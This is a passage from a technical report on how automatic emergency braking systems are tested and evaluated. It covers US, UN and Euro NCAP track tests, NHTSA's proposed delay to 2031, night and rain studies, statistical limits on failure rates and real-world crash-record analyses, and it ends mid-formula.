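The pedestrian dummy is soft, has moving legs, and travels on a belt or a low platform that the car can drive over. The car target is a set of foam panels under a printed cover, and it comes apart on impact. Both reflect radar and infrared light roughly as a real person or car would, because the test has to work for every type of sensor.

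A pedestrian test usually goes as follows:

1. The test team checks that the light, wind, temperature and road surface are within the permitted limits.
2. Robots control the steering and speed, so that each approach is nearly identical.
3. A computer starts the dummy at the right moment for the car to hit it at a set point across its front, if the car does not brake. At "25 percent", the dummy has crossed a quarter of the car's width.
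4. The car approaches, and instruments record when it warns, when it brakes, and its speed if it hits the dummy.
5. The team repeats the test at higher speeds.

The pass criterion varies between tests. The US standard, FMVSS 127, requires the car not to touch the target. UN Regulation 152, which applies in Europe and Japan among other places, allows the car to hit the target at a reduced speed in the higher-speed tests. Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings for safety, awards partial credit for reducing the impact speed.

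The UN regulation also allows a retake, which FMVSS 127 does not. The team runs each test twice, and if the car fails one run, it gets a third that it must pass. If the car succeeds in a share *q* of runs, its chance of passing the test is *q*²(3 − 2*q*), so a car that succeeds only 80 percent of the time passes about 90 percent of the time. However, the regulation caps failed runs at 10 percent of all car-to-pedestrian runs, and such a car would probably exceed that cap.

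### The US standard

FMVSS 127 sets a general requirement and a list of tests. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the car must brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph (73 km/h). The speeds at which it must avoid contact on the track are lower:

| Target | Light | Car's speed in the tests |
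|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | Day | 10–80 km/h; 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | Day | 40–80 km/h; 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes |
| Car braking ahead | Day | 50 and 80 km/h |
| Adult crossing from the right | Day and dark | 10–60 km/h |
| Adult running from the left | Day | 10–60 km/h |
| Child running out from behind parked cars | Day | 10–50 km/h |
| Adult standing in the car's path | Day and dark | 10–55 km/h |
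| Adult walking ahead, away from the car | Day and dark | 10–65 km/h |

In the darkness tests, ambient light must not exceed 0.2 lux, so there are no street lamps, and the car has to pass with its low beams and again with its high beams. But the standard tests for children only in daylight, so a car that never recognised them at night could pass every test.

Two further tests check for false braking. In the first, which mainly tests the radar, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks. In the second, it drives between two parked cars. Both take place at 80 km/h, and the system must not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more of deceleration. Braking just below this limit for one second would still cause a noticeable jolt and slow the car by almost 9 km/h. Neither test includes an overpass shadow, a plastic bag or a roadside sign, and a few runs without false braking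 can't establish how often it happens per million kilometres.

The standard also requires a warning light. According to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*, the car must alert the driver to a malfunction and to any adjustment that stops the system from meeting the requirements. This matters in bad weather, when a blocked camera may force the system to reduce its performance. However, the light only comes on for problems the system detects, so it won't warn the driver when a learned model misses a pedestrian without any sign of trouble.

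US testers must use a dry road and may not test during precipitation or when fog reduces visibility. The daylight tests also exclude driving directly towards or away from a low sun. A pass therefore does not show whether the system works with a wet windscreen or in sun glare, though the general requirement to brake has no exception for these conditions.

### The proposal to wait until 2031

Carmakers have to comply with NHTSA's automatic emergency braking rule by 1 September 2029, or a year later if they build in small volumes. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both dates back by two years, which would make the main deadline 1 September 2031. The extension is still only a proposal, although NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reads as if it were final. The notice of proposed rulemaking is open to comments for 60 days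 after publication, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule.

Shepardson (2025), in *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates*, reported that NHTSA was already planning in September 2025 to propose a two-year extension. Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* describes a March 2026 court filing in which the government confirmed that it was preparing the change.

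NHTSA's main technical reason comes from preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars for its own rating programme. It reports that current systems have difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement contains no figures, so it is unclear how many cars hit the dummy or how fast they were going when they did. NHTSA also has a legal reason. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and according to Land Line, the notice warns that cars unable to meet the standard would be "prohibited from sale".

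This is a considerable change from NHTSA's view in 2024, when it called the technology mature enough to require and expected many cars to comply before the deadline.

The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), asked a federal appeals court in January 2025 to review the 2024 rule, and the court has put the case on hold. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French version of a Reuters report, the association considers the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology. It singles out the requirement to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It also predicts that, without substantial changes, cars will brake erratically and some models may disappear from the market.

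The argument about erratic braking has some physical basis. With a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², a car at 80 km/h needs 42 m to stop, so it must trigger braking 1.9 seconds before it would hit a stationary car. At 100 km/h it needs 62 m and must trigger braking 2.2 seconds before. An attentive driver may still be planning to change lanes at that point, so the earlier the car brakes, the more often it will brake unnecessarily. But the 100 km/h tests are less demanding than they sound, because a robot also presses the brake pedal in those runs, though too gently to stop in time. The car must avoid the collision without that help only up to 80 km/h.

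Safety groups reply that the industry has had enough time. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety says in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) that the 2024 rule gave carmakers over five years, and that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB. The group also opposes any weakening of the requirements, which NHTSA's request for comments on their practicability and on false braking could lead to. The National Consumers League (2026) also objects to the delay. The president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, had already told Carrier Management (2024) that even the long wait until 2029 was unnecessary.

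IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fitted AEB to nearly all the vehicles they sell in the US up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). The commitment was to install AEB, and a system that works at 40 km/h in daylight may be far from passing a test at 80 km/h or in the dark.

In 2024, AAA, the US motoring organisation, drove model year 2024 cars at a stationary car target. The cars avoided every collision at speeds up to 35 mph (56 km/h), about three-quarters of them at 45 mph (72 km/h), and none at 55 mph (89 km/h). This supports NHTSA's claim that current cars fall short at high speed. These tests can't show whether new cars will still fall short in 2029, and carmakers have less reason to hurry if the deadline is postponed.

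Boursorama reports that NHTSA had estimated the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. If the delay eliminated that benefit for two full years, about 720 more people would die, though the real number depends on how many cars would meet the standard voluntarily.

The proposal also makes two technical changes. It clarifies how far a test speed may deviate from the nominal one, and it adds a procedure for checking that the system detects a malfunction and alerts the driver. This procedure would make the warning-light requirement easier to enforce.

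### Euro NCAP's wider range of tests

A carmaker that knows the exact speeds and positions used in a test can adjust its system to do well under those conditions. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues report evidence that systems can perform well within a narrow set of tests without doing equally well outside it. The team includes Euro NCAP staff and engineers from its test laboratories, so they are describing a scheme they helped design. Euro NCAP has varied its tests since January 2026 to address this problem.

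The score for frontal collisions now has three parts:

- **Standard range, about 80 percent.** These are the basic tests, at a grid of speeds and impact points.
- **Extended range, about 10 percent.** These are harder versions, such as higher speeds or a target that overlaps only slightly with the car's path.
- **Robustness layers, about 10 percent.** These are small changes to a basic test, such as a different starting position or an object beside the road.

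The grid for the test with a car braking ahead used to consist of four cases, with one speed and one impact point. It now has eleven speed combinations and seven impact points.

Euro NCAP's laboratories investigated the layers by changing one detail at a time and checking whether the car still braked. For a pedestrian crossing from the far side, they added a speed bump, a parked car, traffic cones or a second pedestrian. They dressed the dummy in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress, stopped its legs from moving, or had it jog on the spot. They turned the car target by 45, 135 or 180 degrees. They also steered the test car gently from side to side, as a human driver might.

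Some cars' performance dropped sharply after changes as small as a few traffic cones along the road. Palao and colleagues found that variations in the target's speed, direction or starting position generally reduced performance more than changes in what the sensors detected, but for some cars a parked vehicle or a slightly rotated target was critical. The published overview covers four cars and groups the results into broad bands, and the team calls the work exploratory. It shows that such weaknesses exist, but not how common they are among cars on sale.

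The team does not try to separate perception failures from decision failures, because Euro NCAP rates what the car does and leaves its maker to find the cause. A developer building a safety case does need to separate them, because they require different repairs. If a car fails to brake because of cones beside the road, for example, the developer needs to know whether the detector missed the pedestrian or the tracker merged her with a cone.

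### How a laboratory checks the maker's claims

No laboratory could run every combination of speed, impact point and layer, so Euro NCAP asks the carmaker to predict the results and then checks a sample. For changes in movement, such as the target's speed or starting position, the procedure works like this:

1. The maker predicts how the car will perform across the grid, from simulation or its own tests.
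2. The laboratory picks cells of the standard range at random, along with one robustness layer for each scenario.
3. It runs the selected tests with the layer in place. The car has to do at least as well as the maker predicted for the closest cell.
4. If the car does worse, it loses the layer for that scenario, and the laboratory runs the remaining tests without it.

A car earns robustness points in a scenario only if it has scored at least half the available points in that scenario's standard range. This keeps a weak system from using robustness points to make up for a poor standard score.

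Random selection makes exaggeration risky. If a maker's predictions were too optimistic in 10 percent of cells, ten random checks would have a 65 percent chance of including at least one of those cells. The checks test only whether the predictions are accurate. A maker that honestly predicts poor results would pass them, so the score has to reflect how good the predicted results are.

Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives the laboratories precise layouts. In the basic version of one daytime test, an adult dummy starts 4 m to the side of the car's centreline and walks into its path from the near side at 5 km/h. One layer raises the dummy's speed to 8 km/h. Another starts it a quarter closer, at 3 m. For a car 1.8 m wide and an impact at 25 percent of its width, and ignoring the time the dummy takes to get up to speed, the layers change the time available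 considerably:

| Version | Time from first step to impact | Dummy's distance from the car's path when braking must start |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, 5 km/h from 4 m | 2.6 s | 1.5 m |
| Closer start, 5 km/h from 3 m | 1.8 s | 1.5 m |
| Faster, 8 km/h from 4 m | 1.6 s | 2.6 m |

The last column assumes a car travelling at 50 km/h that needs 1.4 seconds to stop, as in the earlier examples. With the faster dummy, the car must start responding about a quarter of a second after the first step, while the dummy is still 2.6 m outside the car's path. Real people at that distance often stop at the kerb. A developer could pass this test by making the system brake for anyone who moves towards the road, and only a test with a pedestrian who stops in time would reveal the unnecessary braking.

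For the clutter layers, the laboratory can place a parked dark SUV, a standing pedestrian, a rubbish bin, a street lamp, a traffic light, a sign, two bicycles or a row of four bollards near the dummy, most of them 1 to 1.5 m from its path. For obstruction, it can reverse the order of two parked vehicles so that the larger one hides the dummy for longer, or have the dummy walk out between them.

To create glare, a car facing the test vehicle is parked in the next lane with its low beams on, 1.5 to 2.5 m behind the pedestrian dummy's path, so the dummy appears almost directly in front of the headlamps. The street lamps are also on, so the test does not cover the harder case of high beams on an unlit road.

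### Darkness, glare and rain compared

Euro NCAP relies mainly on the maker's own recordings from real roads for changes in appearance, light and weather, but not for changes in movement. The laboratory may check clutter, obstruction, headlamp glare and darkness on the track if Euro NCAP asks, but it does not check rain, fog, dirt on the sensors or low sun. For weather and low sun, the maker must show that the function remains available, though some loss of performance is acceptable.

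| Condition | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 | Euro NCAP 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the dark | Tested without street lamps | Not tested | Tested, with street lamps for crossing pedestrians; maker's data for scenarios normally run by day |
| Low sun | Excluded | Excluded | Maker's data |
| Oncoming headlamps | Not tested | Not tested | Maker's data, with possible track check |
| Rain and fog | Excluded | Excluded | Maker's data that the function stays available |
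| False braking | Steel plate and parked cars | Review of the maker's evidence | No such test among the robustness layers |

None of the three schemes includes driving a car at a dummy in the rain, for practical reasons. Natural rain changes from minute to minute, so two cars tested on the same afternoon may face different conditions. A wet track also adds differences in grip. A hall or track with sprinklers can solve part of the problem, as Sezgin and colleagues showed with their controlled rain, but Euro NCAP would need the same rain at every laboratory.

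A system can also be available without being effective. It could stay switched on in heavy rain, fail to detect pedestrians until they are 20 m away, and still count as available. The maker's recordings could show this if they included enough encounters with pedestrians and someone independent examined the misses. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that relying on makers' data leaves Euro NCAP less than fully independent on these points, and call this reliance transitional. They also accept that a car can earn a good rating with little robustness. Under the current weights, a car could lose every point for the layers and keep up to 90 percent of the frontal-collision score.

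### Independent tests at night and in rain

Organisations other than regulators have tested some of the missing conditions. In 2022, IIHS introduced a night test on an unlit track. In one scenario, an adult dummy crossed the road as the car approached at 12 and 25 mph (19 and 40 km/h). In the other, an adult dummy represented a person walking along the edge of the lane, and the car approached at 25 and 37 mph (40 and 60 km/h). IIHS ran the tests with low beams and with high beams. Of the first 23 vehicles, four earned the top rating, seven the second, eight the third, and four no credit. These cars are now several years old, so the results don't describe current models, but they show how widely systems marketed as detecting pedestrians can differ in the dark.

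IIHS then tested the effect of clothing in a study published in January 2025. It drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the road at night, under different levels of street lighting. The dummy wore either dark clothes or clothes with reflective material. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent, while the Subaru Forester hit it only once. Reflective strips, which help human drivers notice a person, often made no difference to the Honda's and Mazda's performance or made it worse.

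IIHS used a single dummy and three cars, so the percentages don't apply to other cars. But poor light alone doesn't easily explain the result, because a reflective strip returns more light to the camera. Bright bands in the dark probably look unlike the pedestrians in the training data. If so, a road worker in a reflective jacket would be at greater risk than someone in a plain coat. SMIRK showed a similar problem when its anomaly detector rejected the construction worker. The Forester's result shows that this weakness is avoidable.

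In 2021, AAA simulated moderate to heavy rain by spraying water onto the windscreens of four 2020 models. The cars hit a stationary car target in 17 percent of runs at 25 mph (40 km/h) and in 33 percent at 35 mph (56 km/h). The spray affected the camera's view through the windscreen but not the air further ahead or the tyres' grip, so the test isolates the effect of wet glass and probably understates the total risk. The target was a car, which is larger and easier to detect than a pedestrian.

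### What a pass proves about a learned model

Passing a track test is good evidence that everything after detection works. It shows that this car, with its production sensors and brakes, can recognise this target and stop in time from the tested speed. The test includes the car's real processing delays, brake pressure and nose dip under braking, which a simulator only estimates.

A track test is weaker evidence about recognition, because the model might have been trained on the dummy. Test dummies are standard products, so a developer can buy one, film it and add the images to the training data. The track result would then resemble a test on training data and would not meet AMLAS's requirement for unused verification data, however carefully the laboratory ran the test.

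Engineers can tune a car to the test without being dishonest. They normally test it on the same kind of track, with the same kind of dummy, for months before its official assessment. Each time they change a threshold because the car braked late, they fit the system a little more closely to that dummy. Euro NCAP's variations make it harder to tune for particular speeds, positions and background objects, but do less to prevent tuning for the dummy. Variation in the dummy's appearance is one of the robustness layers, but Euro NCAP assesses it from the maker's data, not on the track.

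A developer can compare how well the model detects the dummy and real people. Volunteers can walk the dummy's route while the car records from a parallel lane, or drives towards them and stops well short. The useful result is the distance at which the model first reports each person reliably, because a pass or fail can hide a large difference in that distance. For example, the model might first report the dummy at 70 m and volunteers in similar clothes at 40 m. At 60 km/h, the car needs 26 m to stop on a dry road, so it would stop for both, and the track test would not reveal the difference. On a wet road it needs 36 m, which leaves 34 m to spare for the dummy but only 4 m for a person. At that speed, the car covers 4 m in a quarter of a second.

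The developer can also train a second version of the model without any images of the dummy. If that version detects volunteers as well as the original does but performs much worse on the track, the original passed partly because it had trained on images of the dummy. If both versions pass, the developer has a stronger argument that the model recognises people in general. Either way, the safety case should state how many images of test dummies the training data contain, because an assessor can't judge the track result without that number.

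## How much evidence is enough

SMIRK braked in all 25 of its simulated pedestrian scenarios, and a car can pass an official track test with a similar number of runs. A developer who wants to draw a conclusion about failure rates from tests with no failures has to work out how often the system could fail and still pass every run.

### What a run of passes proves

Suppose the system fails in a fraction *p* of encounters, and each test is an independent encounter drawn at random. The system passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run has only a 5 percent chance:

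(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the limit is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Passes without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 13 (SMIRK's shape scenarios) | 21% |
| 25 (SMIRK's pedestrian scenarios) | 11% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the true failure rate were above the 95 percent confidence limit, a test run with no failures would occur less than 5 percent of the time. This does not mean that the rate has a 95 percent chance of being below the limit.

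A good system can easily fail such a test. If the true failure rate is 0.5 percent, half the limit for 300 passes, the chance of 300 passes in a row is only 22 percent. The developer can allow for a few failures, provided they fix the number of tests and the permitted failures in advance:

| Failures allowed | Tests needed for a 1% limit, approximately |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
| 2 | 630 |
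| 5 | 1,050 |
| 10 | 1,700 |

With 1,700 tests and ten permitted failures, the same system passes about 76 percent of the time. If the developer retrains the model after a failure, the count has to start again because the earlier tests were run on a different model.

The safety claim has to hold in every condition cell. The five weather states and four light levels used earlier give 20 cells, and showing a failure rate below 1 percent in each requires 300 tests per cell without a failure, or 6,000 in total. If every cell must pass, the developer needs no statistical correction for testing 20 cells at once, because even the worst cell has to pass. The developer does need a correction if they drop failed cells from the ODD and claim safety in the rest, because about one of the 20 cells would pass by chance even if the true failure rate were 1 percent in all of them.

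### Why the tests have to be random

A trained model that has stopped learning gives the same output every time it receives the same input. Pai therefore defines its failure probability through the inputs:

*P*(failure) = Σ *I*(*x*) × *f*(*x*), summed over all inputs *x*

Here *I*(*x*) is 1 if the model gives the wrong output for *x* and 0 if it gives the right one, and *f*(*x*) is how often *x* occurs in use. The only randomness is in which inputs occur, so a test estimates the probability of a wrong output only if inputs appear in it as often as they do on the road.

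Hand-picked scenarios do not meet this condition. Suppose the system always brakes in the 90 percent of encounters that are easy and fails in half of the 10 percent that are hard. The true failure rate is 5 percent, but a developer who picks 300 easy scenarios gets 300 passes, and the formula wrongly gives a limit of 1 percent. Choosing difficult scenarios usually overestimates the failure rate, which is the safer error, but only for the kinds of difficulty that somebody thought of. SMIRK's 25 scenarios came from pairwise selection, so the 11 percent limit only illustrates what 25 random tests would have shown.

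Tests also have to be independent. Repeating one simulated scenario 3,000 times with identical inputs counts as one test. Encounters recorded on the same drive share a windscreen, a street and often the same rain, so their results tend to be correlated. A common correction divides the number of encounters by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number per drive and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, 300 encounters from 30 drives are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 percent to about 5 percent.

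### The distance needed in each condition

Suppose night rain makes up 1 percent of driving and a car meets a pedestrian in its path once every 1,000 km. Collecting 300 such encounters in night rain would take 300,000 km in those conditions, or 30 million km of driving overall. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, collecting 300 encounters with children in night rain would take 300 million km overall.

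Showing that false braking is rare takes a similar amount of driving. To support a limit of one false braking event per million km, test cars have to drive 3 million km without one. That would take 100 cars 75 days, driving eight hours a day at an average of 50 km/h. Supporting the same limit in night rain alone would take them about 20 years.

The developer can shorten testing by driving only on wet nights. But the sample then represents the nights and roads the team chose, which may have more street lamps and milder rain than customers will encounter.

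### Why miles are the wrong unit for missed detections

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* made the classic calculation of this kind for self-driving cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it does no worse. This figure again comes from the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

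Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent takes 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years with the same fleet. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 reply on a system-safety mailing list, questions the size of that fleet and calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. That is realistic for cars that customers already own, but the evidence then comes only after the cars are sold. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo of between 5 and 30 billion miles to show various improvements over human drivers. It criticises all three for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes instead.

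Driving any of these distances would not show that AEB works, because AEB acts only in rare emergencies, unlike a self-driving system, which controls the car for every mile. A car with its AEB disconnected could cover millions of miles without a death because its driver would do the braking. The developer therefore has to count missed detections per encounter, and 3,000 suitable encounters are more informative than 275 million uneventful miles.

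Someone also has to find those encounters without relying on the system under test. If the developer searches the recordings for moments when the model detected a pedestrian, the count will leave out every pedestrian the model missed entirely. Labels from a separate lidar, or a human review of randomly chosen stretches of video, avoid this problem.

### Testing rare conditions more often

Importance sampling lets the developer test rare, dangerous conditions far more often than they occur, then correct for having done so. The developer draws *n* scenarios with known test frequencies *g*(*x*) and gives each failure a weight equal to its real frequency divided by its test frequency:

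*p̂* = (1/*n*) × Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) × *f*(*x*ᵢ) / *g*(*x*ᵢ)

Suppose dense fog occurs in 0.5 percent of real encounters. The developer runs 2,000 simulations, half of them in fog. The system fails in 100 of the 1,000 fog runs and in none of the others. Fog is 100 times as common in the simulations as in real encounters, so each fog failure has a weight of 0.01. The estimated failure rate is therefore 100 × 0.01 / 2,000, or 0.05 percent. Random testing would have needed about 200,000 runs to produce 100 failures.

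An error in the assumed frequency of fog changes this result proportionally. If fog actually occurs in 1 percent of encounters, every weight doubles and so does the failure rate, to 0.1 percent. With 1,000 fog runs, the sampling uncertainty is about plus or minus 19 percent. Running ten times as many would reduce it to about 6 percent, but the result would still be wrong by a factor of two. Weather records may not show how often encounters happen in fog, because drivers avoid some foggy roads and pedestrians avoid others.

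The 1,000 runs outside fog produced no failures, so they add nothing to the estimate. But by the rule of three, the failure rate in those conditions could still be as high as 0.3 percent, which is six times the estimated contribution from fog. The developer therefore needs many tests in ordinary conditions too.

The results of an evolutionary search cannot go directly into the formula, because nobody knows how likely the algorithm was to select each scenario. It is sounder to use the search to find the dangerous regions, then draw new scenarios from them with stated probabilities. The estimate will omit any scenario that has no chance of being drawn, however common it is on the road.

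### Counting earlier evidence

Bayesian methods combine new tests with what the developer already knew. The prior is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the new tests, and each result updates it. In a simple version, the developer treats earlier evidence as equivalent to *m* passes. After *n* new passes, the failure rate has a 95 percent probability of being below

1 − 0.05^(1/(*m* + *n*))

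Suppose the previous version of the model passed 2,700 random encounters and the new version passes 300. Counting everything gives 3,000 passes and a limit of 0.1 percent. But retraining may have changed how the model behaves, so an assessor might count only a tenth of the old passes, which gives a total of 570 and a limit of 0.5 percent. If the assessor counts none of them, the limit is 1 percent. This tenfold difference comes entirely from a judgement about how similar the two versions are.

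Conservative Bayesian inference asks for a less detailed prior. The developer states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at most some low value ε, and the calculation assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with that statement. After *n* passes, the probability that the rate is no higher than a target *b* is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ)

If the developer is 90 percent sure before testing that the failure rate is at most 0.01 percent, about 830 passes give 95 percent confidence in a target of 0.1 percent, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. If the developer is only 50 percent sure, it takes about 3,300 passes. The method reduces testing only when the developer starts out confident, so the safety case has to justify that confidence with evidence independent of the new tests.

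### Extrapolating from near misses

A collision is rare, but a car that stops with half a metre to spare is less so. Near-miss extrapolation records the gap left in every encounter and estimates from the small gaps how often the gap would reach zero. The simplest version assumes that the number of cases falls exponentially as the gap shrinks:

*P*(collision) = *P*(gap below *u*) × e^(−*u*/σ)

Here *u* is the threshold that defines a near miss, and σ is the average amount by which near misses fall short of it. Suppose a car completes 10,000 encounters without a collision. In 200 of them it stops with less than 5 m left, falling short of the 5 m threshold by an average of 0.8 m. The estimated collision rate is 0.02 × e^(−6.25), or about 0.004 percent. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.03 percent for the same 10,000 encounters.

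The estimated collision rate is sensitive to the shape of the curve. If the true average shortfall is 0.9 m, which 200 near misses can't rule out, the collision rate is twice the estimate. Extreme value theory offers more flexible curves, but the developer still has to extend them into a region with no data.

The method also assumes that collisions are worse versions of the observed near misses. This may be reasonable for late braking, where the gap shrinks gradually as the delay grows. But a learned model that mistakes a pedestrian for background doesn't brake, so the outcome can change from a comfortable stop to a full-speed collision with nothing in between. Ten thousand gaps from successful detections contain little information about this kind of failure, which is the main concern with a learned model. Gaps recorded in customers' cars are also harder to interpret, because the driver may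 have produced them by braking.

### What crash records show

Crash records provide evidence from real driving, without simulators or dummies. The largest study is *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). Carmakers and NHTSA share data in PARTS through MITRE, a non-profit organisation. For this study, nine manufacturers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles, and MITRE matched them to police-reported crashes in 16 US states between 2016 and 2023.

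The records don't include how far each car drove, so the study used quasi-induced exposure. This method uses a type of crash that AEB shouldn't affect, being hit from behind, as a measure of how much a group of cars is on the road. The reduction is

*E* = 1 − (*A*₁/*B*₁) / (*A*₀/*B*₀)

where *A* is the number of pedestrian crashes, *B* the number of times cars were hit from behind, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for cars with and without pedestrian AEB. PARTS includes cyclists and scooter riders among the pedestrians. With AEB there were 4,168 pedestrian crashes and 290,485 control crashes. Without it there were 12,883 and 660,072.

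These raw counts give a reduction of 26 percent. After PARTS adjusted for the driver, light, weather, vehicle type and model year, the reduction was 9 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3 to 14 percent. The model-year adjustment matters because newer cars tend to crash less even without AEB. Hardly any recent cars lack AEB, so PARTS had to assume that the trend among unequipped cars from 2015–2019 continued.

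PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), published that November, broke the results down by injury:

| Crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Into the rear of another vehicle, all severities | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| … with moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| … with serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |
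| With a pedestrian or cyclist, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |
| … with moderate or worse injury | 7.9% | 2.1–13.3% |
| … with serious or fatal injury | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8% |

The evidence that AEB prevents rear-end crashes is strong. The evidence also shows a benefit for pedestrians, but the reduction in crashes could be as small as 4 percent or as large as 13 percent. PARTS could not produce a stable estimate for deaths alone or separate crashes that AEB prevented from those it made less severe.

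False braking could bias these figures in AEB's favour, and the method can't measure the harm it causes. If a car brakes for a shadow and the car behind hits it, the crash goes into the control group. That makes equipped cars look as if they drove more, so their rate of pedestrian crashes looks lower than it is. If false braking caused equipped cars to be hit from behind 5 percent more often, the true reduction in pedestrian crashes would be about 4.5 percent instead of 9. There is no sign that the effect is this large, and PARTS cites separate work with mileage data in support of the control group.

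### Darkness and rain in the crash records

IIHS, the insurers' research body, reported in *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) that cars with pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) had 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, and 30 percent fewer with injuries. The reduction was 32 percent in daylight and 33 percent in darkness with some lighting, but there was no difference at night on roads without street lamps. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in those conditions, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022).

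In the abstract of *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, Cicchino (2022) reports no evidence that the systems worked on dark, unlit roads, at speed limits of 50 mph or more, or while the car was turning. With relatively few crashes, the study could have missed a small benefit. But the finding for unlit roads agrees with the weak night results of camera detectors and the uneven results on IIHS's own unlit track.

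PARTS did not find that the effect of pedestrian AEB varied with light or weather, but this doesn't contradict IIHS's results. If 15 percent of the pedestrian crashes in the January study happened on unlit roads at night, an estimate for those crashes alone would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, larger than the 9 percent overall effect. PARTS also used a strict statistical criterion for reporting differences, and acknowledges that it may have had too few crashes to detect them.

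There were enough data on rear-end crashes to show that AEB prevented a smaller share of them in darkness, in bad weather and on wet roads. Wet roads lengthen the stopping distance, so the smaller benefit in rain doesn't show that the detector performed worse. PARTS could not separate the effects of rain and wet roads because the two occur together so often. Neither group has established whether AEB's benefit for pedestrians is smaller in rain.

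AEB was also less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a lorry, although the samples were small. These vehicles may be harder for a learned model to recognise than ordinary cars. Car models that failed the AEB tests in NHTSA's rating programme prevented fewer rear-end crashes, which is some evidence that results from track tests with a car target carry over to the road.

### Why the records describe older systems

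The averages in the PARTS data mainly describe older systems, because a 2015 car could appear in eight years of crashes but a 2023 car only in 2022 and 2023. Newer systems are probably better, since the reduction in rear-end crashes rose from 46 percent for model years 2015–2017 to 52 percent for 2021–2023. The improvement for pedestrian AEB was not statistically significant.

PARTS also groups systems with little in common. Its data don't distinguish camera-only systems from those that also use radar, or show whether the driver had switched AEB off. A carmaker seeking approval for a new learned model can't claim the average reduction for it, because the model may use different sensors and training data from the systems studied. A software update can also replace the model in a car that already has a crash record.

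Collecting enough crash data on a new model takes a long time. Even with a very large comparison group, a study would need about 900 pedestrian crashes in cars with the new system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 9 percent reduction. Developers can therefore use crash records to correct a safety case after release, but they still need other evidence before release.

### Conditions nobody sampled

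If a developer could draw tests at random from all future driving, the rule of three would cover rare conditions as well. Any group of conditions that made up more than 0.1 percent of encounters would probably appear at least once in 3,000 tests. Real test programmes draw from particular roads, seasons and years, so some conditions have no chance of appearing. The overall failure rate then has two parts:

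*p* = (1 − *h*) × *p*ₛ + *h* × *p*ₕ

Here *h* is the share of real encounters that the sampling could never have included, *p*ₛ is the failure rate in the conditions it could include, and *p*ₕ is the failure rate in the conditions it could not. Passing more tests lowers the upper limit on *p*ₛ only. If *h* is 0.5 percent and the system fails in all of those encounters, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is about 0.6 percent after 3,000 passes and would still be 0.5 percent after a million.

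Pai notes that learning theory can put a probabilistic bound on how much worse a model does on new inputs than on familiar ones. Such bounds normally assume that the new inputs come from the same distribution as the familiar ones, but that assumption is in doubt here.

One proposal is to estimate how much remains unseen. The Good–Turing method, developed in wartime codebreaking, sorts a random sample into kinds and counts those that occur exactly once. If any one of these encounters had been missing from the sample, its kind would have been unknown. The chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is therefore about

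*N*₁ / *n*

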